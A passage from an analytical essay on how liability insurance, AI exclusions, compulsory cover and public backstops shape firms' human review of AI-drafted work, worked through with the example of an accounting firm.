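Competition is a bigger obstacle. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and customers to press AI insurers to keep their assessments light, as they did with cyber insurers. If one insurer requires a person to review every AI answer and another charges somewhat more but doesn't, most firms will choose the second, because reviewers can cost far more than the difference in premium. Specialist insurers already compete for customers who want to run AI without a person approving each decision.

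Insurers could avoid being undercut if they all used the same wording. Many American insurers already share ISO's forms, and Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much federal antitrust law, though not when they organise a boycott. ISO could write an AI exclusion that doesn't apply to work a person has reviewed. But each insurer would still decide whether to attach it, and one that wanted to grow could leave it off.

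The insurer must also be able to tell whether the firm complies. CSIS regards insurers' inability to verify how customers use AI as the most basic failure in this market. Trout points out that insurers can test AI systems cheaply by attacking them, but such tests don't examine the human reviewers. Most accounting firms are also small, and Trout finds that insurers work much less to reduce losses at small companies than at large ones, because inspections cost too much relative to the premium.

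One workable check would be for the firm to slip 50 answers with known mistakes into its accountants' queue and withdraw them before they reached a client. If the accountants caught 20, the insurer could be fairly confident that they catch between 28% and 54% of similar errors. That range is too imprecise for setting a price, but the test would expose a firm whose accountants only click "approve". No insurer appears to have announced such a test.

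Outside inspectors could verify AI systems. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that allows the state to license up to five independent organisations to do this, in a voluntary pilot that starts in July 2027. Courts will give a system's verified status a defined weight as evidence. CSIS recommends the idea in a paper funded by Fathom, the non-profit that proposed it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that AI developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, a conflict of interest similar to the one alleged at AIUC. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they verify. Those rules would remove the most obvious conflicts, but verifiers would still want repeat business from the developers.

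Finally, the firm compares what it would lose without cover with what it would save without reviewers. It keeps the reviewers if

saving from autonomous operation < claims it would pay itself + business it would lose − premium it no longer pays

Suppose autonomous operation saves the firm $300,000 a year in accountants' time. Without insurance, the firm expects to pay one $400,000 claim every ten years, or $40,000 a year, but it saves the $30,000 annual premium, so losing insurance costs it only $10,000 a year on average. A cautious partner might pay a good deal to avoid a sudden $400,000 bill, but probably not the $290,000 a year that the firm gains on average by operating autonomously without insurance. If clients who bring in $500,000 of annual profit will hire only an insured accountant, losing insurance costs the firm more than autonomous operation saves, and the insurer's power over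 the firm comes mostly from those clients.

### What an exclusion does to oversight

An insurer that excludes AI losses has no reason to inspect how people at the firm check the AI, to ask about those checks at renewal or to record what went wrong after a loss. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal". But the firm now bears the whole loss, which gives it a stronger reason to check the AI.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much the firm has to lose. Suppose human review costs $12,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $400,000 claim from 10% to 5%. The review prevents an average of $20,000 in losses a year, so it is worth doing. The table shows how much of that $20,000 the firm would save under different arrangements, with the same $25,000 deductible as before.

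| Arrangement | Firm's yearly saving from review | Does review pay for the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Insured, at the same price with or without review | $1,250 | No |
| AI excluded, firm has $1 million to lose | $20,000 | Yes |
| AI excluded, firm has $150,000 to lose | $7,500 | No |
| Insured, with a premium that falls by the insurer's full saving | $20,000 | Yes |

An AI exclusion improves oversight at a richer firm, which had little financial reason to review the AI's work while its insurer paid for errors. It does much less at a poorer firm, which would go bankrupt before it had paid its client in full. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Insuring that firm would protect its clients better, and the right premium would also make review worthwhile. But to set that premium, the insurer must know how many errors review prevents, and insurers lack the data.

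The figures also depend on the firm knowing about the exclusion and judging its risks correctly. A partner who never read the endorsement will be no more careful than before. One who has read it may stop keeping records of which answers AI drafted, because the insurer could use them to refuse a claim. Without those records, the firm would have more trouble finding out where its system goes wrong.

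### Companies outside insurers' reach

The largest technology companies can do without most insurance. Amazon, for example, can raise money in debt markets or use its captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Matt Gaschel, a senior manager of corporate risk and insurance at Amazon, told Lior that the company bought cyber insurance from outside insurers and had met no significant AI exclusions. He saw some value in separate AI insurance, but not enough to justify the price, and predicted that Amazon would eventually buy only the cover its contracts require. For cyber insurance, the required minimum is usually $10 million to $25 million.

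An insurer that threatened to withdraw $25 million of cover would have very little influence over how Amazon supervises its AI. A captive insurer would have even less, because its parent company owns it. Trout makes this criticism of captives that insure only their parent, and adds that they do nothing to coordinate safety across an industry.

Leading AI developers want more insurance than they can buy. CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That limit is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

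A developer with $300 million of cover and billions of dollars of possible claims already bears most of its own risk. Its insurers can ask about its safety practices, but the developer has far more money at stake than they do. The insurers also have no say in whether an accounting firm that uses the model reads what it writes.

### Would compulsory insurance help?

Governments could require insurance for firms that would rather go without it than accept an insurer's conditions. Massachusetts did this for car owners in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, like that required for nuclear power. The insurers' investigations would then push developers to spend more on safety.

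The nuclear record gives this some support. Insurers inspect American nuclear plants, and Trout describes their early pricing as remarkably accurate. By the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout also argues that overconfident companies buy too little insurance if left to choose, and that these are the companies most in need of an outside check.

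Insurers themselves are less keen on compulsory AI insurance. Insurance Europe, their European trade body, objected in 2024 that it "can only work for mature and homogenous markets". Lior adds that a duty to buy a policy may achieve little when neither insurer nor customer knows what it covers. CSIS doubts the nuclear comparison, because the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI into millions of processes. The Institute for Law & AI, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), objects that insurance alone will not make companies bear the costs they cause. If the law does not hold the accounting firm liable for an unreviewed answer, its insurer has nothing to pay and so no reason to care whether the firm reviews answers.

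Trout accepts some of these points and proposes a narrow rule. It would apply to a few leading developers, cover only catastrophes and prohibit each developer from relying on a captive, an insurer that it owns itself. Ideally, the developers would together form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A single specialist insurer could afford deep expertise and would not lose customers to a laxer rival.

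A broad rule would require every firm to have insurance, but insurers would still compete to sell the cheapest policy that satisfied the law, and would still struggle to check the human reviews. Under a narrow rule, a mutual without competitors could insist on human approval of the most dangerous actions, such as giving an AI agent control of a power grid. But the companies that profit from autonomous AI would own the mutual, and the rule would not apply to the accounting firm.

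Compulsory insurance can also weaken the insurer's threat to refuse claims. Governments impose it mainly so that victims get paid, and a client with a $400,000 loss needs the money whether or not an accountant read the AI's answer. Lawmakers would therefore have good reason to stop insurers from refusing a claim over a skipped review, much as the minimum terms for English solicitors limit exclusions. The insurer could still charge more or decline to renew. If every insurer declined, the firm would have to start reviewing or close, but this would happen only if the insurers found out about the skipped reviews.

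### What a public backstop would change

A public backstop is a government promise to pay part of losses too large for insurers. The United States created one for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Lior, once the Treasury has certified an attack and losses have passed $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums, and the government pays 80% of the rest. Total payments stop at $100 billion a year.

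Suppose a similar scheme covered AI, and a flaw in a popular model cost an insurer $1.1 billion. If the insurer had collected $500 million in premiums the year before, it would pay the first $100 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $300 million in all. The government would pay the other $800 million.

The case for such a scheme is that insurers exclude AI partly because they fear this event. If their losses were limited, they could cover ordinary AI mistakes again, and paying for those mistakes would give them a reason to ask who checks the work. Gaschel thought a cloud outage of 24 to 48 hours could drive insurers out of the market. Lior doubts lawmakers will act before a catastrophe, since the terrorism scheme also came after one.

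The case against it is that insurers take less care with the government's money. If better oversight had prevented $200 million of the losses in the example, the insurer would have saved only $40 million. CSIS prefers the nuclear model, in which each operator's own insurance pays first, the whole industry pays next and the government pays last. A July 2026 report by AIUC, Aon and others outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

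CSIS argues that the backstop will cost nothing if the optimists are right, because it will never pay. But even before anyone claims on it, insurers that expect help with the worst losses can hold less capital against them and spend less on preventing them. That would matter most for monitoring, which helps insurers mainly by stopping a common flaw before it causes thousands of claims. Lawmakers could preserve the incentive to prevent losses by covering only those at firms that had monitored their systems and could switch them off.
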